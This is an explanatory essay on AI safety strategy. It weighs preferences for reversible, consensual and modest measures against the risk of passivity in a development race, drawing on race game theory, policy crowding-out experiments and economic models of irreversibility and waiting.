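# When caution, reversibility and cooperation norms cause AI safety efforts to fail

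## What are the caution norms, and why do people working on AI safety hold them?

The caution norms are three preferences about how to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. They favour actions that people can undo, actions that other parties agree to, and actions that are modest in scale. Many people who work on AI safety hold these norms in some form, largely because they believe earlier and bolder efforts backfired. The main objection is that the norms can lead to passivity while AI companies keep racing.

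Those companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in only four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The developers now believe they could be close to automating AI research itself. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Some researchers expect worse. The essay *The Problem* gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, with anything like today's methods. Amodei disagrees and argues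 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small. Both camps worry about a race, in which each developer or state speeds up because it expects its rivals to. The July signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### Reversible, consensual and modest moves

A reversible move is one whose effects people can undo later with little loss compared with the stakes, such as a temporary pause. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's security and its alignment, the fit between an AI system's behaviour and what people intend. The company can resume when it chooses. Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety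 progress by January did not satisfy the company, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

A consensual move is one that a person or institution makes only with the agreement of everyone whose agreement they consider necessary. Agreements among developers are one example. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). On 29 September, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police" (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, reprinted from Axios). Because the accord is voluntary, it binds only those who signed it, and only for as long as they wish.

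A modest move asks for little, or changes little, compared with the size of the problem. One example is Amodei's proposed legal requirement that companies disclose serious incidents they attribute to a new frontier model (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). On its own, this requirement would leave a company free to train and release what it likes, as long as it tells the public what went wrong. Amodei's full package is less modest because it would also let the government block training and releases.

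A measure can satisfy one preference and fail another. Anthropic did not ask its rivals for permission to delay its own training. A treaty that halted frontier training worldwide would have the consent of the states that signed it, but it would not be modest. Drastic action is a measure that is large, hard to undo or imposed without the consent of some parties. It may be lawful and peaceful, and the treaty would qualify on scale alone. Some people treat the norms as a presumption that a good enough argument can overcome, while others treat them almost as a veto. The case against the norms is strongest when they are treated almost as a veto.

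### Why the norms arose

Safety advocates can point to an effort in their own field that may have made things worse. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) records that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By Amodei's account, he was working on the risks of AI by 2016 and came to think that a careful company at the front could pull the rest of the industry towards better practice. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

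A second source of the norms is backlash, as Ngo (2024), who then worked at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, steers jobs and grants to people who share its worries, and tries to keep some research from release. Outsiders cannot easily check motives, so they judge these actions by their effect on the balance of power and resist them. Ngo's examples of resistance include public criticism of billionaire philanthropy, journalism with a conspiratorial slant, and a movement to speed up AI and keep it open-source.

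Ngo thought the deeper problem was believing that it is your job to "ensure" a good outcome. In his view, people who believe this try to control others who might wreck the plan. The attempt backfires, which makes them more worried, so they seek more control. Ngo recommended work that looks legitimate to outsiders, such as informing the public or preventing concentrations of power, and contributions that help if the wider world cooperates. This is a reason to seek consent and limit one's ambitions, but Ngo qualified it by warning that attempts to avoid bad publicity often do more harm than the publicity. A later commenter on his post doubted that the advice mattered much, at least in the United States, arguing that AI safety will polarise voters as it becomes prominent, however tactful its advocates are.

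The third reason is doubt about whether a given effort helps at all. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, put the odds that his actions do more good than harm at worse than 51 to 49. In an October 2025 interview, excerpted in *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*, he gave the example of people getting excited about a promising alignment technique and trying it instead of another approach, only for it to fail where the other would have worked. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, described a similar dilemma in an interview the following month. Having only a few AI companies makes coordination and regulation easier, but it leaves a very powerful technology in very few hands. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) had already written *Safeguarding the safeguards* to help supporters of alignment work avoid its potential adverse effects.

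When people can barely predict whether an effect will be good or bad, it makes sense to prefer reversible actions and to keep mistakes small. Consulting others first also guards against the unilateralist's curse, in which many parties could each act alone and the one that most overestimates the action's value is the one that takes it. But Karnofsky's doubts apply to modest actions as well as bold ones. His examples of possible harm include ordinary technical research and a safety researcher who annoys the wrong person.

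### Pessimization

Ngo calls the worst kind of backfire "pessimization", which means bringing about the opposite of one's goal, and he divides it into three types. In direct pessimization, an enemy chooses whatever will harm your interests most, as in revenge or the terror bombing of civilians. In indirect pessimization, other people use ideas, arguments or tools from your work to produce the result you feared, even if they bear you no ill will. In perverse pessimization, the group officially devoted to a goal works against it. This can happen because the group's standing depends on the problem persisting, or because members gain status by openly flouting the group's values.

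Ngo's main AI example is of the indirect type. Early safety advocates did much to raise awareness of the risk from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work), but they had few workable proposals for what newly worried people should do. As a result, much of that awareness led people to found the companies now racing to build the technology. He suspects that tests for dangerous capabilities will similarly help developers reach those capabilities sooner.

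Fear makes this sort of failure hard to think about. Ngo argues that the more people dread missing their goal, the more urgently they feel that "something must be done", and the more they avoid considering how their actions might backfire. The problem is worse in groups that treat self-criticism as taboo.

*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* disputes both the concept and the example. Its author offers plainer explanations, namely that some people ignored advocates' warnings about AI, others heard that AI would be huge but missed the threat, and opportunists used safety talk to raise money. The author thinks the fair comparison is with whoever would have taken the advocates' place, probably AI optimists who would hardly have noticed the risks until too late, and that the safety community did well by that standard. The author also predicts that talk of pessimization will flatter people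 who "wisely stayed home" and can boast of having made nothing worse. In his reply, Ngo agreed that the concept is dangerous and that people could use it to demoralise others. He added that a motive of avoiding something is very bad for steering.

Neither side denies that people from the safety community helped start these companies. They disagree about what would have happened otherwise, which no record can settle. The episode is a good reason to think hard about how people will respond to a warning, but a weaker reason to do less, since Ngo's own diagnosis is that the advocates lacked workable proposals, and being timid would not have produced any.

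### The objection

Critics of the norms think that looking for downsides has already caused delays. Gabriel Alfour, who writes about the campaign group ControlAI, recalled in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that some people had cited "downside risks" and advised focusing on "current issues" instead. He thinks they were wrong. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign about binding regulation, extinction risks and superintelligence. This is good evidence that talking frankly about extinction can win allies, though gaining lawmakers' support is still some way from passing a law.

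Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model to estimate that Anthropic's precautionary six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model understates the effect slightly. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements are compatible because Amodei is describing the company's sacrifice, while Lifland is estimating the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

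In its strongest form the objection has five premises:

1. The default is a race. Unless someone intervenes, developers and states will keep speeding up because they expect their rivals to.
2. The race is itself dangerous, and people could not undo some of the harm it may cause.
3. The caution norms restrain mainly the people who hold them.
4. Some measures that the norms rule out would reduce the danger by more than their own backfire risk would add to it. (Backfire risk is the chance that a measure causes the very harm its makers wanted to prevent.)
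5. Harm that people allow by holding back matters as much as equal harm that they cause by acting.

If the first four are true, following the norms can raise the total risk. The fifth is also needed to conclude that people who want less risk should sometimes break the norms. The objection does not depend on the most extreme proposals, such as a pivotal act. A pivotal act is a single act that would stop all other dangerous AI projects, and writers usually imagine someone using powerful AI to carry it out.

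The first four premises are factual, and the evidence for them is uneven. The evidence of a race includes an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But developers do sometimes stop. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind faster ones. This supports the claim that restraint mainly burdens those who accept it, although OpenAI has an interest in rules that bind its competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology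 council, dismissed Amodei's similar proposals as "regulatory capture".

Experts disagree about the danger of the race. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) gives the basic argument that safety progress takes time, and that a developer without enough time at each stage cannot make the next stage safe. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is enough, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The claim about drastic measures is the hardest to test, because it compares an untried measure with a future that hasn't happened yet. One signatory of the July statement wanted international action but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

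The fifth premise is about values, and so is any view about whose consent a measure needs. Someone can accept all four factual premises and still keep the consent norm if they think it wrong to impose a large risk or restriction on people who have not agreed to it, even when doing so lowers the overall danger.

Another objection to caution is that it forgoes the benefits of AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because it would, among other things, delay medical treatments. The passivity objection is that caution can allow catastrophes, so someone who expected no benefits from AI could still raise it. Concern about lost benefits is a reason to build faster, but most people who raise the passivity objection want tighter limits on everyone building AI.

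Amodei's other reason, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, is closer to the passivity objection. Both start from the idea that restraint binds only those who accept it, and this leads Amodei to keep a careful company at the front. Four years earlier, Grace (2022) wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity can either try to build a safer one first or try to stop anyone from building such machines.

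## How can restraint by careful people leave a race untouched?

A developer that slows down doesn't slow its rivals. They still have their computers and their reasons to hurry, and they may pick up the customers and researchers it loses. Whether its restraint makes anyone safer depends on how they respond. Caution can also fail more slowly, when a modest measure uses up the support that a larger one needs, or when small concessions add up to a change nobody can reverse.

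### When would a rival follow?

Grace used three simple games to question the habit of calling AI development an arms race. In each game, two players decide whether to spend one unit on building. In the ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither built, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In what Grace calls the suicide race, if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both lose ten units, so neither has a reason to build.

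Her third game lies between these two. If anyone builds, there is some chance of doom, which costs both players ten. If they survive, a lone builder takes ten from the other, while two builders take nothing from each other. At a 50% chance of doom the expected payoffs are:

| | Rival builds | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 each | You −1, rival −10 |
| **You abstain** | You −10, rival −1 | 0 each |

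A player who abstains alone loses ten whether the outcome is doom or a win for the rival. In this game, each player does best by doing whatever the other does.

Grace points out that very low odds of doom would turn this into the arms race and very high odds into the suicide race. She doesn't give the thresholds, but they follow from her payoffs. If p is the chance of doom, building against a rival who abstains yields 9 − 20p and abstaining yields 0, so building is better when p is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, building yields −1 − 10p and abstaining yields −10, so building is better when p is below 90%.

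When the chance of doom is below 45%, each side builds regardless of what the other does, so one-sided restraint doesn't improve safety. At a 20% chance of doom, two builders expect to lose 3 units each. If one abstains, it expects to lose 10 units and its rival expects to gain 5, but the chance of doom is still 20%.

When the chance of doom is between 45% and 90%, the players are in an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to be restrained. Restraint can work here if the rival sees it in time and believes it, so a secret pause achieves nothing, and neither does a promise that the rival takes for a bluff. By the same arithmetic, if the chance of doom is 50%, a player must be at least 80% confident that its rival will abstain for abstaining to be the better bet. If the chance of doom is 60%, the player need only be 50% confident.

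Above 90%, neither side should build, even if the other does. In this range, restraint doesn't require an agreement, as long as both sides recognise the danger.

That last condition also matters in the other ranges. Suppose a careful developer puts the chance of doom at 50% and its rival puts it at 20%. The rival will build regardless. Knowing this, the careful developer expects to lose 6 by building and 10 by abstaining, so it builds too. Amodei makes a similar argument for keeping a careful company at the front. Changing the rival's mind about the danger would do far more here than setting a good example.

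Grace says that she made the numbers up, and it is questionable that her payoffs make losing to a rival as bad as extinction. If doom is a loss of 100 instead of 10, the lower boundary falls from 45% to about 8%, while the upper one stays at 90%. The upper boundary doesn't move because a player who is sure the rival will build faces the same risk of doom either way, so that risk doesn't affect the player's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds, using a different model, that a greater catastrophe does not deter the race. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

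Both findings are consistent with Grace's game. Higher stakes don't deter a player who is certain that its rival will build, but they matter a great deal to a player who has any doubt. If doom is a loss of 100 and has a 50% chance of happening, a player should abstain once it thinks its rival is more than 8% likely to abstain too.

The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that faster development lowers the chance of solving the main technical safety problems. A small increase in the chance of doom is enough to reverse the choice. If doom is again a loss of 100 and has a 50% chance when the rival builds alone, abstaining gives an average loss of 55. Joining the race gives an average loss of 51 if the chance of doom stays the same, but 56 if it rises to 55%. Even so, *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether to race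 against an opponent who is certain to race.

Grace built a more elaborate model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and part of each player's safety work helps the other. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into capabilities. The other player should still put all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because its work gets the rival halfway to full safety. Grace doubts that her models are very good and concludes only that the case for racing is far from obvious. But the example suggests that a careful developer achieves more by moving its effort into safety work than by stopping, as long as rivals use the results.

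### Trading safety for speed

In Grace's simplest games, a player either builds or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how careful to be. Chance sets each team's capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and the team picks a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The model also includes enmity, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

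In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s times e more to the team than losing. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety, while a higher μ increases it, because cutting safety gains a team little when capabilities differ widely.

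Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting μ = 2 and maximum enmity into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because it lets teams judge when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to skimp on safety. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close contests. At maximum enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 in capability keeps only 30% of full safety.

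There are exceptions. With two teams, μ = 1 and half the enmity, the chance of disaster is 42% with public knowledge and 56% with private knowledge. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

In the model's no-information case, the risk falls from 60% to 50% if one careful team out of five gives up. If another team takes its place, the risk returns to 60%.

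Staying in the race but refusing to cut corners can make disaster less likely. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, μ and enmity are the same as in the table, and one team publicly commits to full safety. A stronger rival can then win without cutting corners. A weaker rival needs to cut only enough to close the capability gap, and gives up if the gap is too large. The paper doesn't consider this case, but calculating it from the model shows the chance of disaster falling from 42% to about 17%, and the careful team's chance of finishing first falling from one in two to one in eight.

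So a careful team can make the world safer by losing the race. This result depends on the model's assumption that the rival fears a disaster as much as the careful team does and cuts corners only to win. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger lacks that reason to be more careful when competition eases.

### Who gains when a careful developer slows?

*Racing to the Precipice* describes a race that teams run once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern of play, the firm behind always races, while the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. The pause holds back the frontier, meaning the most advanced capability that either firm has, but only while the lead lasts. If American companies are rarely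 more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a leader that pauses alone can't delay the frontier by much more than that.

Under the same pattern, two firms that are level with each other both pause if the gap between capabilities and safety is small enough, and both race if it is larger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh) finds that pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite because they model a single race, where a team uses information about capabilities to decide when to gamble. In a continuing race, each firm can also use that information to see that the other is holding back.

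Pressure to slow down can affect developers who care about safety more than those who don't. Scott Alexander argued in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that if safety advocates tried to shame AI companies, they would mostly harm the ones capable of feeling shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought the lead would then pass to companies just behind them that cared less, such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. When he considered American regulation, he added a third possibility, that China would reach it in 2048.

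Alexander invented the dates, and he admitted that much depends on them. A delay of thirty years instead of four might give researchers time to transform alignment.

He also worried that safety advocates who turned against AI companies might lose their influence, along with the goodwill of AI researchers in general. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them access to the latest models and listened to proposals for common policies. A company that slows down alone also risks losing influence, since rivals have less reason to copy the practices of a firm that has fallen behind. It may also find its own standards harder to keep. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people's choices depended on their position in the race and on how their opponent behaved. But these findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial race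 in which the risk fell only on the person who took it.

If pressure mainly slows careful companies, that is as good a reason to want rules that bind everyone as it is to avoid singling those companies out. Alexander was ready to accept regulation that let only three large companies work on human-level AI and required them to go slowly. His main doubt was whether China would ever agree to anything similar.

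Grace argues that when careful developers hold back, less careful ones won't always take their place, partly because restraint can spread without a treaty. If many people come to think AI research is harmful, stigma and local laws can discourage even people who don't share the worry. She points out that hardly any country pursues cloning or genetically modifying people, although doing so might make it more competitive. China imprisoned someone who edited the genes of babies. Restraint is harder to achieve with AI, because companies already sell it and investors expect more.

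Her other reason is that people can be wrong to believe they are in a race. She thinks the idea of a race persists even when the incentives don't support it, and that people expect their opponents to hold whatever false beliefs would keep them racing. In the assurance range, two players who each wrongly believe the other is committed to building will both build, and both will regret it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar shift in academic work on rivalry between states, with some scholars now calling the race a "trust dilemma" instead of a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, one-sided restraint is most useful as a signal, and a government that wants to slow down should tell its rival so. Grace observes that if fear of China is all that stops the United States from acting, China is well placed to propose that both slow down.

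### When a modest measure displaces a larger one

Modest measures can reduce support for stronger ones if they leave people feeling that someone has dealt with the problem. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in 2019 with six experiments, most of them on climate policy. In the first, 201 people imagined being policymakers and read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge" that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Some participants could choose only whether to adopt the tax, and 70% adopted it. Others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% of them adopted the tax.

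The effect varied in size. In a repeat with more people, support for the carbon tax fell from 72% to 63%, and in another version, which stressed what the tax would cost households, it fell from 46% to 38%. Neither drop was statistically significant. In a further experiment, support fell much more, from 45% to 26%. A general dislike of adopting two policies at once doesn't explain that fall, because support was still 44% when the second policy was a nudge about retirement saving.

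People with experience in public policy were also less likely to support the carbon tax after considering the nudge. Among 641 alumni of a public policy school, over half of whom had held roles that influenced policy, 76% supported the tax when they considered it first and 59% when they considered the nudge first. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

In the last experiment, telling people how little the nudge would achieve removed the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when it came first, 60% when the nudge came first, and 72% when the nudge came first with a plain statement of its small impact. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes worked about as well, and neither message significantly changed support for the nudge. False hope about the nudge seems to explain much of the drop in support for the tax, though even people who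 knew the tax was more effective were less willing to adopt it when the nudge was available as an alternative.

The experiments used hypothetical choices about climate and pensions, so they show how one AI safety measure could crowd out another, but not that this has happened. A voluntary accord between companies would do this if legislators took it as a reason to put off a law. The experiments suggest that supporters of a modest measure should keep it and be frank about how little it achieves. Lifland's low estimate of what Anthropic's delay achieves is a good example.

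Small measures also count. Even a few days' delay is worth having if it doesn't lose the support needed for a longer one. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk often treat a limited delay as no delay at all, and a rule that misses some dangerous projects as worthless, which she considers a bad mental habit.

### Small concessions that add up

A safety team at an AI company might accept a shorter test before one release, then agree to give an AI agent wider access to the company's systems, then accept a tighter deadline because the last release went well. The team could easily reverse each decision at the time. But once customers and colleagues have spent a year building their plans around all three, reversing them might mean withdrawing a product many people depend on.

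The economist Alfred Kahn called a related problem the "tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which ran in all weathers but was slow and uncomfortable. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that people travelled by car, bus or air when they could, and that the railway closed the line in May 1959 for lack of revenue. The closure dismayed commuters. They had only ever decided how to make each trip, but the railway had to decide whether to run trains at all. Kahn wrote that consumers can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

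The ecologist William Odum applied the idea to land and water in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Between 1950 and 1970, hundreds of small conversions destroyed almost half the coastal marshland of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Odum pointed out that nobody had planned this, and he thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshland. People also damaged the Florida Everglades one canal, road or well at a time, and by 1982 it was unclear how anyone could reverse the damage.

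People usually apply the preference for reversible moves to one step at a time. This is a serious problem because whether a step is reversible can depend on how many others came before it. Draining one small marsh does little harm to a coast with many, but draining the last one destroys the habitat.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because no traveller could have saved the railway alone, whereas there are few frontier developers and each can see that its choices matter. A safety team that makes every concession itself is in an even better position, because it can count them. Kahn proposed asking what Ithaca's residents would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep their trains. Before its first concession, a safety team could similarly ask whether it would accept the whole likely series if someone proposed it all at once.

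When many separate parties make the decisions, none of them can apply that test for the rest. Odum wanted stronger bodies at higher levels of government to decide the larger question directly, but he warned that such bodies get caught up in their own procedures and leave the decisions to the lower levels by default.

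## When does waiting keep options open, and when does it close them?

The case for preferring reversible moves comes largely from the economic idea of option value, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Waiting often preserves this value, but a choice can also disappear while people wait.

### Why an irreversible step should clear a higher bar

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Development is permanent, while preserving the area leaves the decision open. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop than one who ignores that prospect, even if the planner is not risk-averse. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the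 irreversibility effect.

A made-up example shows how this works. A dam would bring benefits of 10 this decade and 10 in the next. Leaving the valley alone is worth 5 this decade. In the next decade the wild valley will be worth either 24 or nothing, with equal chances, and by then people will know which. The planner has three choices:

- Building now is worth 20.
- Promising never to build is worth 17, which is 5 plus an average of 12.
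- Waiting and then deciding is worth 22, which is 5 plus half of 24 plus half of 10.

A planner who compares only the first two choices builds the dam. Waiting is better than either, because the planner can keep the valley if it turns out to be precious and build if it doesn't. The option value is 5, the difference between 22 and 17, and the dam isn't good enough to justify giving that up.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their results for all-or-nothing choices or linear benefits. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

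Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes. He separates the value of staying flexible from the special character of some losses, such as the loss of something unique. A government that puts off an AI law for a year can never get the year back, but this matters for option value only if the delay removes a choice or makes it much harder to carry out.

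### When inaction is irreversible too

Waiting is safe in the dam example because the valley will still be there in ten years. Climate policy is harder because waiting and acting are both hard to reverse. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so people can't simply undo a decade of emissions. But money spent replacing coal plants is also hard to recover if the danger turns out to be small.

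Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed how the prospect of learning more should affect pollution policy. It gives people a reason to emit less now, in case the damage is severe and permanent, but also a reason to invest less in pollution control now, in case the investment proves wasteful and can't be undone. Whether policy should become stricter or looser depends on which irreversibility matters more.

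Kolstad's companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), modelled the problem numerically and found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases. Economists who later added avoidable catastrophes to this kind of model found that the build-up mattered more than the risk of wasted investment, so the theory doesn't favour waiting in general. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* also suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. A temporary tax is an early action that people can still reverse.

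The answer depends largely on whether people learn faster than the situation gets worse. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) makes this point about the climate. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is more valuable if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when regulators know little about an irreversible harm, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, this could mean paying now for inspectors and monitoring equipment so that a government could halt dangerous training if it needed to. A government that waits without buying these may find in three years that it has no way to halt training, even if it decides to.

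Economists who study business investment apply a similar test. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier work that a sequence of decisions isn't automatically an option. It is one only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real decision still to make. In AI policy, "wait and see" often fails this test because nobody has said who will decide, when, or with what authority.

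### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the same tension in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to decide what to change. By the time they understand the harms, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended decisions that people could correct cheaply once they discovered a mistake.

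The worry about losing control of machines in this way dates back to at least 1872, when Samuel Butler wrote that people should watch the rapid progress of machines and see it "checked while we can still check it" (quoted in Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026, *Technology Speed Limits*).

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show why waiting doesn't always resolve the dilemma. People learn about a technology partly by using more of it and partly as time passes. Some side effects appear only at a large scale, while others take years to appear at any scale. AI researchers can spend a pause studying the models they already have, but they can't directly test a more capable model that nobody has built. They therefore learn little from a pause if most of what they need to know comes from building stronger models, but they have no time to learn it in a race if most of it comes from patient study.

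People also need time to use what they learn. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out one possible sequence: detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, and intervene. If people detect the problem late, a measure that would have worked earlier may be useless. In an epidemic such as COVID-19, infections can double several times while officials work through these steps. One remedy is to agree in advance on limits that take effect automatically at a warning sign, before anyone fully understands the cause.

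### A simple model of waiting

The model below illustrates the balance between learning and delay. Its numbers are made up and are not estimates of the danger from AI. In the model, a group is considering a drastic measure against a danger that may not be real.

- **p** is the chance that the danger is real.
- **L** is the loss if the danger is real and nobody stops it.
- **K** is the cost of the drastic measure, which prevents the loss completely.
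- **h** is the hazard of delay, meaning the chance that action against a real danger comes too late if the group waits.

Waiting for one period reveals for certain whether the danger is real. Acting now costs K in every case. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger. If there is, the group loses L with probability h and otherwise pays K. Acting now is better when it costs less than waiting does on average:

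K < p[hL + (1 − h)K]

Subtracting pK from both sides gives

K(1 − p) < ph(L − K)

The left side is what the group can expect to save by not paying for a measure it never needed. The right side is the extra loss it can expect from being too late. Dividing by p(L − K) gives the threshold:

h > K(1 − p) / (p(L − K))

With K = 10, L = 100 and a 20% chance that the danger is real, acting now is better than waiting if the hazard of delay is above 44%. At a 50% chance, the threshold is 11%.

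The drastic measure might also backfire. A 5% chance that it causes a loss of 100 adds 5 to its expected loss, so K becomes 15. (In general, K becomes K + 0.05L.) At a 20% chance of danger, the threshold then rises to 71%.

| Chance that the danger is real | Act now if the hazard of delay is above | The same, with a 5% backfire risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | Never |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% | 18% |
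| 80% | 3% | 4% |

If the group could learn nothing by waiting, it would act whenever the expected loss, pL, was greater than the cost. At a 20% chance of danger, the expected loss is 20, twice the cost of a measure with no backfire risk. But because the group can learn by waiting, waiting is still better unless the hazard of delay is above 44%. This is the higher bar for acting that Arrow and Fisher described. As the hazard of delay rises towards 100%, the expected loss needed to justify acting falls towards the cost.

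Two people can use this formula and disagree without either being reckless or timid. If the hazard of delay is 30%, someone who puts the chance of danger at 20% should wait, and someone who puts it at 50% should act.

Very high stakes aren't enough to decide the question either. If L rises from 100 to 1,000, the threshold at a 20% chance of danger falls to 4% with no backfire risk, but only to about 26% with a 5% backfire risk. With that risk, the threshold stays above 21% however large L becomes, because the measure can cause the same catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

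The length of the wait also matters. A hazard of 10% a year seems low compared with a threshold of 44%. But if the truth takes six years to emerge, the hazard adds up to 47%, and the group should have acted at the start. A group that looks only one year ahead, and each time expects the answer within that year, could keep putting off action without noticing that the hazard is adding up.

### What the model leaves out

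Evidence about AI rarely settles a question at once. Suppose that waiting produces only a warning signal, which is right 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real, and that the group acts if the signal indicates danger. At a 20% chance of danger, with no backfire risk, the threshold for acting now falls from 44% to about 19%. Weaker evidence from waiting therefore strengthens the case for acting now, but only if the measure is already worth taking on present evidence.

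There are also options between a drastic measure and doing nothing. Suppose a temporary measure causes a loss of 2 and holds off the danger for the one period needed to learn whether it is real. The group then takes the drastic measure only if the danger is real. With a 20% chance of danger and a 20% hazard of delay, the expected loss is 10 for the drastic measure, 5.6 for waiting, and 4 for the temporary measure. Intermediate measures weaken the case for both immediate drastic action and simply waiting.

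Limited pilots can speed up learning. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* considers a company that can deploy AI fully, wait, or run a limited pilot. If the company waits, it keeps the later choice open but learns nothing about using AI in its own business. A pilot lets it learn this without committing fully. A small inspection scheme for AI developers could do something similar for a government by training inspectors and exposing gaps in the rules before the government had to enforce stricter ones.

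Rivals' reactions could favour either acting now or waiting. Delay is more dangerous than it looks if competitors use the time to build more powerful systems, and less dangerous if they respond with restraint of their own. A drastic measure can also provoke reactions such as retaliation or secret projects, which make it more harmful or more likely to backfire.

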